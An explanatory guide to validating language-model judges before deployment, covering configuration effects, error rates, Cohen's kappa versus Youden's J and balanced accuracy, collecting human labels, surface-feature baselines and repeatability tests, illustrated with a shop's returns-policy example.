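# Validating a model as a judge before deployment: which properties to test and how

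## What a judge model does and what can go wrong

A judge model is a language model that evaluates a piece of work against a criterion. Developers use judges because human graders are slow and expensive, and because much of what language models produce (advice, summaries, long research answers) has no answer key for a program to check it against. The work usually comes from another language model, and sometimes from the judge itself.

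Suppose an online shop's support assistant runs on a language model. A customer asks how long they have to return a pair of boots, and the assistant replies that returns are free within 60 days, but the shop's policy allows only 30. A judge checking this reply would receive the customer's question, the reply, a criterion such as "the reply states the returns policy correctly" and, ideally, the text of the policy. It should return "fail", probably with a sentence noting the mismatch between 60 and 30 days.

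*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines the judge as a function, J(x, c) = y, where x is the item, c is the criterion and y is a verdict from a finite, ordered set, such as fail and pass or the scores 1 to 5. Whether a verdict is right depends on the criterion. The boots reply, for example, fails on accuracy but might well pass on politeness. The rubric is the written form of the criterion, including any score levels.

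### What the verdict decides

A judge's verdicts matter because people or systems later add them up or act on them. On a benchmark, the share of answers that pass becomes the evaluated model's score, and *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) notes that rates of this kind feed directly into capability assessments and release decisions. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes 21 judges at MagicSchool, a company that sells AI tools to schools. Each judge looks for one kind of failure and returns pass or fail with a written rationale. The results go to dashboards, launch checks and a queue that analysts read, and a "fail" can lead to a software fix or a decision not to ship.

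Judges are also used to train models. *FairJudge* (2026) lists preference-based alignment alongside evaluation as a standard use of judges. In this kind of alignment, a model learns from verdicts about which answers are better. A judge that passes the 60-day reply in a launch check lets the shop launch a faulty assistant, while the same mistake in training teaches the assistant to keep promising 60 days.

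### Grading one answer, comparing two, and using a reference

The shop could give the judge one reply and ask for a pass, a fail or a score, which is called single-answer or pointwise grading. Or it could use pairwise comparison, giving the judge two replies, one promising 60 days and one promising 30, and asking which is better. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes the trade-off. Pairwise comparison scales poorly because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of systems. Single scores may miss small differences between answers, and they are likely to change more than pairwise preferences do when the judge model changes. Pairwise comparison can also pick a winner when both replies misstate the policy.

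The two modes also need different human data. Google Cloud's *Evaluate a judge model*, its documentation for checking a judge against people, specifies a human rating of each answer for pointwise judging and a human choice between two answers for pairwise judging.

Either mode can run with or without a reference answer. For the boots, a reference would be a correct reply stating 30 days. Without it or the policy text, the judge has to guess, and 60 days is a plausible returns window. Zheng and colleagues measured the effect on ten maths questions, each graded with the two answers in both orders. With the default prompt, GPT-4 accepted an incorrect answer in 14 of 20 gradings. When the prompt told it to solve the problem before grading, the failures fell to 6. They fell to 3 when the prompt included a solution GPT-4 had produced beforehand, without seeing the answers. So GPT-4 could often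 solve the questions it misgraded, but the wrong answer in the prompt misled it. The sample is tiny and today's models would do far better on these questions, but a judge without a reference still has to supply the missing facts itself.

### Why the whole configuration is the unit under test

A team validates a judge configuration, which is the model version together with its prompt, rubric, output format and sampling settings. Verdicts depend on all of these, so whether a model is a good judge depends on how it is configured. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, also include the parser (the code that extracts the verdict from the judge's text) and any rule that combines several verdicts into one.

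Changing the number scale can change a judge's scores even when the answers and criteria stay the same. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini grade the same answers on thirteen scales, then converted all the scores to a range of 0 to 100. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts, the average was 97.4 with a scale of 0 to 5, 93.3 with 0 to 10, and 89.9 with 0.74 to 1.48. Nobody would choose the last scale, but a developer might switch from 0–5 to 0–10 without a thought. Across all the alternative scales, 14.2% of individual scores moved by more than 10 points. Scores shifted more on tasks that call for judgment than on tasks with checkable answers.

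Some settings matter much less. In *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), which tests judges on the tool use of AI agents, varying the temperature (which controls randomness) between 0.3 and 1.0 changed the judges' alignment by at most 0.6 percentage points. It is hard to know in advance which settings are harmless, so it makes sense to test the judge in the configuration that will be deployed.

The output format needs particularly careful checking. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, found that 9.7% of their judges' outputs had no usable label, because fields were missing or did not match. In an experiment by Yang and colleagues where two judges debated, the software recorded any unreadable first-round verdict as a vote for answer A. Dussert (2026), in *Who judges the judges?*, saw small models write a reason that correctly named a violation and then return "true", meaning compliant,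 in the field that determined the verdict. Someone reading only the rationales would miss this error.

A judge's configuration can also change without any action by the company using it. When a vendor upgraded one of MagicSchool's judge models, the pass rate for factual accuracy fell from 97% to 11% in a day, and the team spent considerable time establishing that the drop came from the measurement rather than the product. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, warn that hosted models drift across provider updates, sometimes without notice. They tested several models with built-in reasoning switched off and make no claim about those models with it on.

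Careful studies therefore record in detail how they ran each judge. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) lists each judge's provider, reasoning effort and output limit, states that no temperature or seed was set, and gives the rule for retrying invalid judgments. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) adds access dates and calls its ranking a time-stamped snapshot. Selection can also apply to combinations of model and prompt. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) screens these combinations in stages, first checking that the output has the right structure, and keeps only those that pass each stage.

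### The verdict table

To measure how often a judge is wrong, a team needs reference labels, which are verdicts from experts or a programmatic check. If "pass" is the positive class, each item is a true positive, false positive, true negative or false negative.

| | Work is acceptable | Work is faulty |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge passes it** | Correct pass (true positive, TP) | False pass (false positive, FP) |
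| **Judge fails it** | False alarm (false negative, FN) | Catch (true negative, TN) |

Three rates follow:

- Catch rate = TN / (TN + FP), the share of faulty work that the judge fails.
- False pass rate = FP / (TN + FP), which is 1 minus the catch rate.
- False alarm rate = FN / (TP + FN), the share of acceptable work that the judge fails.

*When Web Agents Finish but Still Fail* (2026) includes a real table comparing a judge's verdicts with people's on the same 50 answers. The judge, GPT-4.1-mini, was given the correct answers. Judge and people both accepted 6 answers and both rejected 42, which is 96% agreement. The judge wrongly accepted one answer and wrongly rejected one. Its catch rate was therefore 42 out of 43 bad answers, but its false alarm rate was 1 in 7 acceptable answers, or 14%. With only seven acceptable answers in the sample, the true false alarm rate could be very different.

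When most of the work is good, a judge can agree with people on most cases and still miss most of the bad work. Jain and colleagues had 14 models judge feedback on 366 faulty student programs. People had labelled the feedback from six of the systems that wrote it. About 7.5% of it was invalid, so a judge that accepted everything would have been right about 92.5% of the time. Most judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but caught under 25% of the invalid feedback.

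These errors distort scores in a predictable way. If g is the true share of acceptable work, then

measured pass rate = (1 − false alarm rate) × g + (1 − catch rate) × (1 − g).

Suppose one assistant is right 90% of the time and another 80%, and the judge has a false alarm rate of 4% and a catch rate of 25%. Their measured pass rates would be 93.9% and 91.8%. Both assistants look better than they are, and the ten-point gap between them shrinks to about two points.

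Those judges date from 2024 and 2025, but newer ones can fail in the same way. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) used current models to look for faulty items in BLiMP, a benchmark of sentence pairs that test grammar. Judges that chose between the two sentences found 9% to 20% of the faulty pairs, while a single human found 47%. When the models rated each sentence separately, they missed fewer faulty pairs but raised more false alarms.

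Papers differ on which class counts as positive, so anyone comparing their figures has to check. Work on monitoring often treats a flag as the positive result. For example, *trajectory-judge* (2026) reports "recall" by type of fault, which is a catch rate in the terms above. Rohlfs and colleagues use "false positive" to mean good work that the judge flagged. *SLMJury* (2026) uses it for the opposite mistake, a wrong solution that the judge accepted, which accounts for 60–65% of the errors of its three best judges.

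### Reliability and validity

In measurement theory, an instrument is reliable if it gives the same reading under the same conditions, and valid if the reading reflects what it is supposed to measure. A judge that passes everything is reliable but not valid, and Chen and colleagues compare it to a thermometer welded to one reading. If it graded the boots reply a thousand times, it would return "pass" every time, so its repeatability is perfect even though its catch rate is zero.

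A judge can be consistent and still biased. Norman and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, scored 0.992 for agreement with itself across repeated runs. In the same study, it favored one of the two answer positions about 69% of the time. Each pair appeared in both orders, so the share should have been near 50%. Much of the model's consistency came from this preference for one position. Reliability is still worth checking early, because a judge that contradicts itself cannot be right both times. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) compares a judge with people only after the judge has passed consistency tests.

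A judge can also do its job correctly and still give invalid results. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) examines a system of several cooperating agents in which the judge looked for statements incompatible with the facts, so an agent that reported a teammate's error counted as having made one. The shop's equivalent would be failing a reply that says "my colleague told you 60 days, but the limit is 30". The same mistake appeared when the labels of three capable judges were scored in the same way, so the problem was the question the judge was asked, and a better model would not have helped. This supports the position of *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) that a judge's validity and reliability need assessing in the context where it will work.

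### How agreement with people became the usual justification

The case for using model judges goes back largely to a 2023 paper by Zheng and colleagues, which introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions. Six models answered the questions, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on which answers were better. GPT-4 agreed with the human votes 85% of the time, while the humans agreed with each other 81% of the time. The argument was that a judge can stand in for people if it agrees with them as often as they agree with each other.

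That comparison leaves out ties and the cases where GPT-4 changed its choice when the answers swapped places. When both are included, with the changed choices counted as ties, the figures are 66% and 63%. The votes also recorded preference rather than correctness. A customer who has never read the returns policy may well prefer the reply that offers 60 days. Even so, agreement became the standard evidence. Norman and colleagues report that validation still relies on the raw percentage, without a correction for chance such as Cohen's kappa.

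### The properties to test

A judge should be tested on more than one measure, because judges make different kinds of errors. In *Judge Reliability Harness*, a testing tool from the RAND Corporation, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) ran four judges on each of four benchmarks and found none that was reliable throughout. In one test they edited 16 records of AI agents at work so that each broke the rubric, and in another they edited 16 so that each satisfied it. Claude Opus 4.5 judged 69% of the rule-breaking records and 94% of the compliant ones correctly. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better on the rule-breaking records, with 88% correct, but worse on the compliant ones, with 75%. These samples are small, but a company worried about an agent making false promises might prefer Gemini's results because it missed fewer violations, while one with an overloaded review queue might prefer Claude's because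 it wrongly flagged fewer compliant records.

The properties below each guard against a separate failure, given here in terms of the boots.

| Property | Failure it guards against |
|---|---|
| Agreement with human labels | Experts fail the 60-day reply and the judge passes it. |
| Repeatability | The same reply passes on one run and fails on the next. |
| Invariance | A correct reply fails after a change of layout, or loses a comparison because it came second. |
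| Sensitivity | Someone changes "30 days" to "60 days" and the verdict stays at "pass". |
| Rubric adherence | The rubric asks about accuracy and the judge rewards a friendly tone. |
| Skepticism | The reply says "I have checked the current policy" and the judge credits the claim without evidence. |
| Steadiness under hints and pushback | A correct "fail" turns into a "pass" after a note that a manager approved the reply. |
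| Competence | The judge cannot work out the return deadline itself, so it misses a wrong one. |
| Independence | The judge favours replies from its own model family, or shares that family's blind spots. |

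## Agreement with human labels

To test agreement, a team has people label examples of the work to be judged, runs the judge on the same examples and compares the two sets of verdicts. The comparison is only as reliable as the human labels. The choice of statistic also matters, because the same verdicts can score very well on one measure and very poorly on another.

### Building the labelled set

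The items should come from the task the judge will face. For the shop with the boots, these are real customer questions and the assistant's actual replies, including replies on rarer topics such as damaged goods. A judge that will compare several assistants needs to be tested on replies from all of them, because its biases can vary with the model that wrote the reply, as Collot and colleagues point out.

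Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, used a sampling method that other teams could copy. They asked language models to write code for predicting risks, such as the risk that a child will be reported to protective services again. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged the code and the accompanying explanation. To check this judge on the newest models, they chose 105 responses that covered five models, three subject areas and every version of the prompt. They made this selection before seeing any of the judge's verdicts. They gathered 45 more responses that used unusual methods or were hard to score, and reported the two samples separately. When a newer version of one of the five models came out, they also labelled 21 of its responses.

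If 5% of the shop's replies are wrong, a random sample of 100 will include about five wrong ones, far too few to measure a catch rate. Collot and colleagues would prefer equal numbers of acceptable and faulty items, but concede that this is hard to arrange because nobody knows which items are faulty until they are labelled. Discarding good items to balance the numbers wastes expensive labels. A practical compromise is to label a random sample, then add a second batch in which faults are more likely, such as replies that customers complained about. The team should keep the two batches separate, because only the random one shows how common faults are.

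Several people should label each item independently, without seeing the judge's verdict. In *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz et al., 2025), three experts scored each of 1,994 answers against a correct answer. The experts first studied worked examples, then took part in a pilot of 350 items. Supervisors checked every pilot label, and production work required 80% accuracy.

Chen and colleagues had three annotators read 478 pairs of sentences and decide whether one claimed more than the evidence allowed, without knowing which sentence had been edited. The third annotator labelled every pair, whereas many projects would have used a third only to break ties. Before collecting any labels, the team set a minimum agreement of 0.75 between pairs of annotators, and later dropped two types of edit that fell short.

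A majority vote can settle most disputes, since only two of those 478 items drew three different answers. But the disputed items are worth reading first, because they can reveal gaps in the instructions. In one batch of 46 edits that added a more precise description of something, one of Chen and colleagues' annotators said 32 times that the claim had changed, while the other two almost never did. This annotator had agreed well with the others on the main batch, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation. The instructions didn't cover this kind of edit. When a team finds such a gap, it should amend the instructions and have everyone label the affected items again. It should also check the judge's rubric, which may well have the same gap. The original labels are worth keeping because they show how often people agree before discussing the answers.

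The team has to hold out part of the labeled set while it develops the judge. Developers usually improve a judge by reading its mistakes and rewriting the prompt, so its results on those items will look better than on new ones. Collot and colleagues require separate data for choosing the minimum passing score, and the same reasoning applies to choosing the prompt's wording and any examples in it. Replies to the same customer question should go into the same part, or the held-out items will be near copies of ones the team has already studied. If the team changes the judge after seeing the held-out results, it needs new items to test the revised version.

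### Cohen's kappa

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of items on which the judge and the reference labels match. Cohen's kappa adjusts that share for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which the two sets of verdicts match, and p_e is the share that would match by luck. For pass-or-fail verdicts,

p_e = (share the judge passes × share people pass) + (share the judge fails × share people fail).

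A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would give.

One of Zhang and Coston's measures shows why the adjustment is useful. The judge had to decide whether each explanation accurately described the code. One of the authors labelled the same 105 responses, with this result:

| | Author: accurate | Author: inaccurate |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge: accurate** | 102 | 3 |
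| **Judge: inaccurate** | 0 | 0 |

The judge passed all 105 items and the author passed 102, so their observed agreement is 102/105, or 97%. The agreement expected by chance is (105/105 × 102/105) + (0/105 × 3/105), which is also 97%, so kappa is 0. The judge caught none of the 3 items the author failed, so its catch rate is 0.

Three faults are too few to conclude that this judge can't recognise an inaccurate explanation, but they do cast doubt on its later ratings. In the main experiment, the judge rated 1,049 of 1,050 explanations from the newer models as accurate in the main child-welfare setting. If the author's rate of 3 in 105 held there, about 30 would have been inaccurate.

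The same judge did very well on another question about the 105 responses, whether the code estimated the right quantity. It disagreed with the author once, for a kappa of 0.947. The published figures imply that about ten responses failed on this question and that the judge found nearly all of them. A judge can therefore be trustworthy on one criterion and untested on another, even on the same items, so each criterion needs its own comparison with human labels.

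On the 45 harder responses, the judge agreed with the author about the explanations 43 times. Agreement fell slightly, to 96%, but kappa rose to 0.646 because the judge now identified some faults. Two different sets of results would give these figures. The judge may have caught two of four inaccurate explanations and raised no false alarms, or it may have caught both of only two inaccurate explanations and wrongly flagged two others. Kappa is the same in both cases because it treats the judge and the author symmetrically, but the catch rate is 50% in the first and 100% in the second. Anyone reporting kappa should therefore also report the catch rate and the false alarm rate.

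### Balanced accuracy and Youden's J

Kappa also depends on how common faults are in the labelled set, even when the judge's error rates stay the same. A judge that catches 90% of faulty work and wrongly flags 5% of acceptable work has a kappa of 0.85 on a set where half the items are faulty, but 0.49 on a set where 3% are faulty.

Collot and colleagues argue against using kappa to choose judges for this reason. They also note that kappa was designed to compare two fallible raters, and say that correcting for chance is irrelevant when the true answer is known. They prefer Youden's J, a statistic from medical testing, which in the terms used here is

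J = catch rate − false alarm rate.

J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses or always returns the same verdict. It also shows how much of a real difference between two systems survives the judge's errors. If two assistants differ by Δg in their true share of acceptable work, subtracting one measured pass rate from the other gives

measured difference = (catch rate − false alarm rate) × Δg = J × Δg.

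The judge described earlier has a catch rate of 25% and a false alarm rate of 4%, so its J is 0.21. That is why it shrank a ten-point gap between two assistants to about two points.

Balanced accuracy expresses the same information on a scale where guessing scores 0.5:

balanced accuracy = (catch rate + 1 − false alarm rate) / 2 = (J + 1) / 2.

Neither J nor balanced accuracy changes with the share of faulty items, provided the faults are similar in kind and difficulty. The judge that passed all 105 explanations has a J of 0 and a balanced accuracy of 0.5.

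A team may pick a different judge depending on which statistic it uses. Collot and colleagues describe two judges that checked 1,000 responses, 83 of which were safety violations.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Violations caught, out of 83 | 63 | 47 |
| False alarms, out of 917 | 133 | 69 |
| Plain agreement | 85% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa (calculated from the counts) | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Youden's J | 0.61 | 0.49 |
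| Balanced accuracy | 0.81 | 0.75 |

Judge B scores higher on plain agreement and kappa, while judge A scores higher on J and balanced accuracy. Judge A is the better choice for ranking systems by how often they commit violations, because it preserves more of the difference between their violation rates. A company deciding what to block or send for review has to consider whether catching 16 more violations with judge A is worth 64 more false alarms. Balanced accuracy weights the two error rates equally, which may not match the company's priorities.

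Collot and colleagues also simulated 100,000 choices among three judges. Choosing by balanced accuracy identified the judge that ranked five assistants most accurately 75.2% of the time, compared with 67.5% for plain agreement and 61.7% for F1, a common score that ignores correct verdicts on one of the two classes. The simulation drew the judges' error rates at random between 0 and 1, so about half of the judges were worse than guessing. Few real candidates are that bad, and the advantage of balanced accuracy could be different among realistic ones. The simulation did not include kappa.

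Norman and colleagues disagree and want kappa, or a similar statistic, to be the main figure reported. The two positions can be reconciled, because the choice of measure depends on where the labels come from. When the labels come from a programmatic check or a settled fact, such as the shop's 30-day limit, the catch rate and false alarm rate describe the judge's performance directly. When the labels are opinions, the team will want to know whether the judge agrees with experts as closely as experts agree with each other. Kappa suits that comparison if the judge and the experts have all rated the same items, because the mix of good and faulty work is then the same for all of them.

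When verdicts have several score levels, balanced accuracy is the share of items the judge scores correctly at each level, averaged across levels. It treats a 4 that should be a 5 as no better than a 1 that should be a 5. Weighted kappa penalises larger errors more. Krippendorff's alpha, a related statistic, can handle ordered scores and more than two raters. Correlation is a poor substitute for any of these, because a judge that scores every answer exactly one point lower than the experts do would correlate perfectly with them without ever giving the same score.

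### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

Norman and colleagues made the broadest recent comparison of agreement figures. In March and April 2026, they ran 21 judges from nine providers on three public benchmarks that ask the judge to compare two answers. The study also covered repeat runs and answer order, and produced about 541,000 judgments in total. For each judge, they subtracted kappa from "exact match", the share of verdicts that match the label.

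| Benchmark | Pairs | What the label records | Range of kappa | Average gap between exact match and kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 2,391 | Which answer people preferred, or a tie | 0.376 to 0.511 | 38.6 points |
| JudgeBench | 350 | Which answer is objectively correct | 0.271 to 0.875 | about 24 points |
| RewardBench | 2,981 | Which answer is marked as the better one | 0.616 to 0.898 | about 10 points |

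On MT-Bench, raw agreement with human labels exceeded kappa by at least 33.8 points for every judge. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa, at only 0.511, although it matched 84.9% of the labels. Norman and colleagues conclude that raw agreement greatly overstates how well judges discriminate. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, which they put at about one third because MT-Bench has three possible labels in roughly equal numbers. They say 85% agreement therefore corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48.

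The arithmetic does not support this. With chance agreement of one third, 85% agreement gives

κ = (0.85 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) ≈ 0.78.

Chance agreement would have to be about 71% to bring kappa down to 0.48, but it is only one third if the three labels are equally common. With chance agreement of one third, a kappa of 0.48 implies observed agreement of about 65%.

The more likely cause is how the two figures treat ties. Norman and colleagues' exact match excludes every pair that people called a tie. Their kappa appears to include those pairs, since they describe it as a comparison with the full set of human labels and use a chance level based on three options. A judge that picks a winner in a tied pair would then lower its kappa but not its exact match.

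A simple calculation shows that this could be enough. Suppose people call 19% of pairs a tie, the judge never does, and the two agree on 85% of the rest. If A and B win equally often, overall agreement is 69%, chance agreement is about 40%, and kappa is 0.48. The original MT-Bench study is consistent with this: GPT-4's agreement with people fell from 85% to 66% when the study counted ties and inconsistent choices. We can also check against RewardBench, which has no ties. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched 95.6% of its labels, which should give a kappa of 0.91 if the two answers are equally likely. The published kappa is 0.898, so chance agreement explains nearly the whole gap here.

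Norman and colleagues do not report MT-Bench agreement with ties included, so this explanation is an inference. If it is right, chance accounts for less of the gap. With ties excluded, there are two options, and 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70. The further fall to 0.48 would reflect real disagreement about which pairs are too close to call. Some teams won't care about that disagreement, such as those that only want to know which of two clearly different assistants is better. A team should still calculate both figures on the same items and state how it handled ties.

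The study's finding that judges' rankings change between benchmarks is better supported. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth by kappa on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 rose from seventeenth to fifth. Eleven of the 21 judges moved by at least four places between benchmarks, and only Gemini 3.1 Pro was in the top three on all of them.

Some of this movement means little, because the MT-Bench kappas are so close together that a tiny difference can shift a judge several places. But the benchmarks also measure different things. Three generations of OpenAI models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4, had almost the same kappa on MT-Bench (0.451, 0.451 and 0.457). On JudgeBench, where the label records which answer is correct, their kappas were 0.309, 0.487 and 0.606. A team that chose its judge by agreement with people's preferences would have seen no reason to prefer the newest model,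 even for checking facts. Norman and colleagues recommend testing on at least one benchmark of preference and one of correctness. The results can help a team draw up a shortlist, but it should base the final choice on labels from its own task.

### When qualified people disagree

If experts often disagree with each other, no judge can agree with all of them. A kappa of 0.6 may then be close to the best possible, though it would be poor on a task with clear answers. Agreement between people on the same items provides a baseline for assessing the judge's agreement with them.

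In Han and colleagues' study, the average kappa between pairs of experts was 0.801. The researchers then tested 54 judge models. Each had to correlate with the experts' average score at 0.80 or higher, and 36 did. Next came what the researchers call a Turing test for judges. They averaged each model's kappa with the three experts and calculated

z = (judge's kappa − mean kappa between experts) / standard deviation of the kappas between experts.

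Models with a z between −1 and 1 counted as human-like, and 23 of the 36 qualified. Four more scored above 1, meaning they agreed with the experts more than the experts agreed with each other. A model's size and fame were poor predictors of whether it was human-like. For example, Qwen3-30B, a fairly small open model, qualified, while GPT-4o and GPT-5-chat did not.

The comparison with experts is useful, but the z-score is unreliable. Three experts form only three pairs, so the standard deviation is calculated from three numbers. Some published scores are also hard to reconcile with the stated average. Qwen3-30B, with a kappa of 0.780, received a z of −0.04, which would put the experts' average near 0.78 instead of 0.801. Comparing the kappas directly is simpler. Mixtral 8x22B had the highest, at 0.813, and GPT-4o had 0.728.

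The judge's agreement with the experts also has to be measured in the same way as the experts' agreement with each other. Suppose three experts and a judge each label 90% of pass-or-fail items correctly and make their mistakes independently. Any two of them agree on 82% of items, but the judge agrees with the experts' majority vote on 88%, because the vote cancels out some individual mistakes. A team that compared 88% with 82% would wrongly think that the judge was more accurate than the experts. Han and colleagues' kappa test avoids this error by comparing the judge with each expert separately.

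The same example helps explain why four models scored above 1. A judge that was always right would agree with each expert on 90% of items, which is more than the experts agree with each other. Higher agreement can therefore be a sign of a better judge. Han and colleagues also consider another explanation, that the model follows the usual view and misses subtleties that divide the experts. Their data can't show which explanation is right. A team could find out by having a specialist use the full evidence to settle the items where the judge and experts differ.

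On some items, more than one verdict is reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls rating tasks with such items indeterminate. One of its examples is rating the toxicity of a comment, which can depend on the cultural context. The usual procedure makes each person choose one verdict and then combines the choices into a single label, which hides that some people could reasonably have chosen a different verdict.

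Suppose the shop's assistant gives the correct 30-day limit but does not mention that the boots must be unworn, and the criterion is "the reply is complete". Four of ten experts think that only "pass" is reasonable. The other six think that either verdict is defensible but choose "fail" when pressed. The majority label is therefore "fail", and a judge that passes the reply counts as wrong, although all ten experts would have accepted its verdict.

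Guerdan and colleagues propose asking people to mark every verdict they consider reasonable, and they call the marked verdicts a response set. The team can then decide what share of people must consider "fail" reasonable before the item counts as a failure. That cutoff is a policy decision, and a shop might set it low for replies about safety recalls and higher for replies about tone. With pass-or-fail labels, adding a "maybe" option records the same information if people always choose it when both verdicts seem reasonable.

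How human ratings are collected can change which judge is selected. The final version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. Judges selected with single-choice ratings performed up to 31% worse than judges selected with response sets, in which raters mark every answer they consider reasonable. The difference arises because people and models resolve ambiguous items differently when they must pick one answer. Response sets add work for little benefit when everyone agrees on the right answer.

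A team should check whether the criterion is just vague before concluding that a task is indeterminate. For example, people would disagree much less about the criterion "The reply is complete" if it listed what a complete reply must contain.

### Labels that surface features can predict

A judge can also agree with correct labels for the wrong reason. Suppose the shop creates its faulty examples by having a weak model that writes short replies answer customers. A judge that fails every short reply will agree with most of the labels without checking any return periods.

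Chen and colleagues looked for this problem in five public label sets that researchers use to validate judges. They trained simple predictors on surface features such as length, punctuation, formatting and the number of hedging words. For the four sets that contain pairs of answers, the predictors predicted which answer in each pair had the better label, a task where guessing would be right half the time.

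| Label set | Share of labels that surface features predicted |
|---|---|
| MT-Bench (human votes) | 67.4% |
| RewardBench | 62.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | 62.4% |
| RM-Bench | 54.7% |

In the fifth set, HelpSteer2, raters scored answers one at a time, and surface features predicted little of their ratings. For comparison, Chen and colleagues ran the same test on a set whose labels came entirely from how its makers had generated each item, and the predictors were right on 99.6% of the pairs.

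RewardBench shows how hard it is to stop answer length from predicting the label. It tried to keep the better answers from being longer than the worse ones, but this reversed the length cue instead of removing it. In the released set, always picking the shorter answer is right 59.7% of the time. RM-Bench includes each answer in three styles and compares across them, which makes style a much weaker clue.

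These results raise the baseline for agreement with human labels. If length and formatting alone predict 67% of the MT-Bench labels, 70% agreement is almno evidence that a judge assesses anything else, even though it is 20 points above guessing. The results do not show that judges rely on surface features. Modern judges agree with the MT-Bench votes well over 67% of the time, at least when ties are left out. Surface features can also have a legitimate link to quality, since a longer answer may be longer because it covers more. Chen and colleagues could not tell whether this explains the 67% figure.

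Chen and colleagues suggest comparing the best surface predictor's agreement with the labels to the agreement that people reach, because the gap between the two is how much a judge can improve on surface features. The predictor should be given items in the same form as the judge. On RM-Bench, for instance, the predictor's chance-corrected agreement with the labels was 0.221 when it was given one answer at a time but 0.095 when it compared two, so the first figure would be the wrong baseline for a judge that compares pairs.

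A team can run this check on its own labelled set in an afternoon. It trains one predictor on length alone and another on formatting and punctuation, tests both on held-out items, and repeats the test with shuffled labels to measure chance performance. If either predictor does well, the team should add good and faulty items from the same source and of similar length. It can also score the judge separately on items where the surface cue suggests the wrong verdict, such as short replies that are correct and long, polished ones that wrongly promise 60 days.

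## Consistency on repeated and reordered inputs

A judge may pass a reply on one run and fail it on the next, or prefer whichever of two replies came first. Agreement figures don't account for this because they assume the judge has one fixed verdict on each item. A team can test for both problems without human labels, because the right verdict doesn't change when the content stays the same.

### The repeat test

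The team sends each item to the judge several times and counts how often the verdicts match. These runs should use the settings planned for production, including the temperature and the amount of reasoning. Each run has to be a fresh request, with no earlier verdict in the conversation. Response caching has to be off, because a cache returns the stored verdict and makes the judge look perfectly repeatable. Norman and colleagues disabled caching and ran each item three to five times. Ayyagari (2026) suggests in *Pinned and Still Unstable* that teams that can't control the provider's cache add a short meaningless string to each prompt.

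Repeatability is the share of pairs of runs that return the same verdict, averaged over the items:

repeatability = matching pairs of runs / all pairs of runs.

Suppose a judge passes the same reply in eight of ten runs. Ten runs form 45 pairs, of which 8 × 2 = 16 disagree, so repeatability on this item, the share of pairs that agree, is 29/45, or 64%. Figures from different papers are rarely comparable because their formulas vary. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) reports the share of runs that differ from the majority verdict, which would be 20% here, while Norman and colleagues report Krippendorff's alpha across runs, which corrects for chance agreement.

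Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't guarantee identical verdicts. Ayyagari ran four judges ten times each at temperature 0, all through Google's cloud platform. On Arena-Hard, two runs of Claude Haiku 4.5 disagreed on 0.13% of comparisons, compared with 4.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The true rates may be higher, since Ayyagari did not block caching and could rule out only a cache that answered every repeated request. He suspects the disagreements come from how providers batch requests and spread them over different hardware, but he did not test this.

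Most items get the same verdict on every run, but where Gemini 2.5 Pro changed its verdict at least once, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time. The measured disagreement rate therefore depends heavily on which items are tested. In a pilot where Haiku compared answers from two related Gemini models, its disagreement rate was 2.9%, about twenty times the rate in the main experiment, which compared ten models with an old version of GPT-4. The output format also differed, so the similarity of the two models may not fully explain the higher rate. Still, a test set of easy comparisons will overstate the judge's consistency.

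Small inconsistencies matter most when software uses the scores to pick the best output. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026), a judge scored eight successive versions of each of 39 tables three times. All three scores matched for 68.6% of the versions, but the top-scoring version, or set of tied versions, was the same in all three rounds for only 41% of the tables.

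### How many runs a stable majority needs

If a judge wavers, a team can run it several times and take the majority verdict. How much this helps depends on how lopsided the item is. When each run independently returns the judge's usual verdict with probability p, the chance that a majority of R runs (R odd) returns it is

P = Σ C(R, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ᴿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than R/2,

where C(R, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of R.

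| Usual verdict's share of runs | 1 run | 3 runs | 5 runs | 15 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 97% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 75% | 75% | 84% | 90% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 57% | 59% | 65% |

Three or five runs settle the mildly unstable items. On an item that splits 55 to 45, even fifteen runs barely help.

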